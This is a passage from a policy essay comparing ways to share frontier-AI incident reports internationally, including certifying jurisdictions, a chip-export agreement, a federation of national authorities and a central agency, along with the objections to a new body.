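A platform host would need access to fewer secrets if it checked governments rather than developers. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed such a body, the International AI Organization, in 2023. Belfield explains that it would monitor and certify jurisdictions, while his own proposed agency would monitor companies and facilities. To certify Canada, for example, Trager's organisation would check whether Canadian law requires developers to report incidents, whether a regulator reads the reports and whether anyone punishes false ones, but it would not need to read a report from the Canadian developer Cohere.

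Civil aviation works in much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose members include the United States and China, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. Governments use these standards to decide which foreign airlines to admit; ICAO does not ground planes itself. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator concluded that Mexico's authorities did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the regulator found that Mexico met the standards again.

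The Mexican airlines lost business because of their government's failings, so they had a reason to press it for better supervision. Certification could give AI developers a similar reason to press their own governments. Suppose 30 countries agree to let their hospitals, banks and ministries buy frontier AI only from developers in certified countries. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in those markets would want its government to qualify, even if that meant more reporting.

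The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, shows that this kind of pressure can work even on countries that are not members. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Experts from other governments review each country, and the FATF can put those with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". Banks then treat transactions with those countries more cautiously. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

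Belfield would use access to chips as the incentive. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries without certified rules. Producers in the chip supply chain are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

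This would be a strong incentive for a country that wants to build data centres but cannot make chips. China might gain access to chips that current export controls deny it, though it would have to accept monitoring by its rivals. The United States would gain much less, because its companies already get the chips first. Belfield also acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that many countries could resent a system that allows some countries advanced chips and refuses them to others.

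Certification has much less effect on the most powerful countries. In 2016 a FATF review criticised the United States for making it too hard to find out who really owns American companies. At the start of 2021 Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. No government was likely to cut itself off from American banks in response. Buyers of AI would face the same problem if they relied on models from an uncertified United States, so a ban on new contracts would be more credible than a threat to stop using existing services.

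### A federation of national authorities

In a federation, each developer reports to its own government, which passes agreed parts to other governments. Tax authorities already do this on a large scale. A multinational group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million files one report with its home tax authority, showing its revenue, profit, tax and staff in each country where it operates. The home authority sends the report to the other countries concerned. The OECD provides the common format and publishes anonymised totals.

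Both the United States and China take part. China signed the multilateral agreement, while the United States makes separate arrangements with individual countries. A federation for AI could allow the same choice. Using one agreement for most members would be much simpler, because 20 countries negotiating in pairs would need 190 arrangements.

The tax system can also withhold data from members that cannot keep it secret. In 2019 hackers stole data on about five million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. Switzerland received bank account data from Bulgaria that year but sent none back, because Bulgaria did not meet the international standard for data security. An AI federation could similarly accept reports from a country with weak computer security and send it basic warnings, but withhold confidential test results until the country passed a review.

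The comparison with tax reporting is limited because companies have a legal duty to file tax reports, while US federal authorities rely mostly on voluntary AI reports. Tax reports are also still useful if authorities take more than a year to exchange them, but a warning about a security flaw may be useless after a day. An AI federation would need a second, much faster channel for warnings.

### One report by two routes

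Suppose that an American developer is testing an unreleased model and finds that it can take control of pumping software used by water companies in the United States and 24 other countries. The model has not broken into anything, so most incident laws do not apply. If every relevant country has joined and agreed to share such findings, the report would travel as follows:

| Step | Federation | Central agency |
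|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer reports to the US authority | The developer sends the full report to the agency |
| 2 | US officials separate what others need, such as the software's name and how to protect it, from the attack method and details of the model | The agency's cleared staff read everything, question the developer and perhaps repeat the test |
| 3 | They send the shared part to 24 foreign authorities | The agency sends a warning to all 25 governments |
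| 4 | Each authority warns its own water companies | Each government warns its own water companies |

The central agency's one clear advantage is that its staff would have complete reports from every country. If a Chinese developer discovered the same weakness a week later, the staff could compare both reports and work out whether the two models were using the same method. In a federation, American and Chinese officials would each have one complete report and only a summary of the other. The federation's advantage is that a single break-in or corrupt employee could not expose every country's secrets.

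**If the United States stayed out**, the report would stop at step 2 under the federation. Officials in Washington might receive it, but they would have no agreement under which to send any of it abroad. Under the central agency, the report would stop at step 1, because the developer would have no duty to report to the agency. If the developer chose to report anyway, it might need an export licence to send the technical details.

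The European Union could fill part of this gap by passing on parts of the safety reports that its AI Office receives, at least to countries with a suitable confidentiality agreement. But a developer's report is due around the time the model goes on sale, and the developer may never file one for a model that only its own staff use. The 24 governments could therefore wait months for a warning or never receive one.

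**If China stayed out**, the American report would still reach every other member. Chinese water companies would depend on the separate channel between Washington and Beijing to learn of it. A Chinese developer with the same finding would report to its own ministries, and neither the federation nor the agency could make those ministries pass it on. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the safety institutes could test the models themselves after release, but by then attackers could download them too.

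A federation would probably work better than an agency if a major power did not take part. Its other members could still exchange reports from victims, customers and their own institutes at little extra cost. An agency with hundreds of staff and no American reports would be paying for expertise it could rarely use. It therefore seems sensible to begin with a federation and let a shared staff take on more work if the two main governments allow it.

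### The case against a new body

Opponents can reasonably argue that there are already too many AI initiatives. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the UN panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and found that people rarely test whether they work. A small regulator that already attends meetings of the OECD, the UN and the institute network might have to send the same expert to a fourth set of meetings. A new body could also give a government an excuse to delay its own law while waiting for international rules. Duplication is a weaker objection to a federation, which would use existing authorities, and to a secretariat that replaced several forms with one.

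Companies could also gain too much influence over the host. Few people understand frontier models well enough to check them, and many of those people work for developers or hope to. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, sits on the UN panel. Her membership does not show that she or the panel is biased. The UN requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same organisation.

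Those rules may be enough for a panel that summarises research, but they would not be enough for staff who read rival companies' secrets or decide whether a company's report is adequate. Such staff should have no financial ties to developers and should have to wait after leaving before they join one. The host would also need to pay enough to attract them, using money from governments rather than from the companies that report.

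Governments can also capture a host. A state that pays most of the budget could press the staff to examine its rivals' companies more closely than its own. Fixed contributions from many countries would help, as would a rule that officials from a developer's home country cannot lead the review of that developer's reports.

Slowness may be the most serious objection to a treaty-based agency. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow and that a model at the frontier one year can be outdated and widely available the next. If negotiators took five years to define a reportable model by its computing power, the definition could miss the most dangerous systems by the time it took effect. Negotiators could reduce this risk by putting the duty to report in the treaty and letting technical staff update the thresholds every few months. Many states would resist this arrangement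 because they would have to accept changes they had not individually approved.

A well-known host could also make people feel safer than they are. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example from aviation, the industry that advocates of certification most admire. The US regulator approved the aircraft after leaving part of the checking to Boeing, and many other regulators largely relied on that approval. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, European regulators a day later, and the United States the day after that.

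If an international certificate for AI oversight were wrong, every country that trusted it could make the same mistake. A hospital might buy a model because the developer's home country had passed a review, even though no reviewer had tested the model. The organization hosting the platform would have to state exactly what it had checked, and importing countries would need enough experts of their own to challenge its findings.
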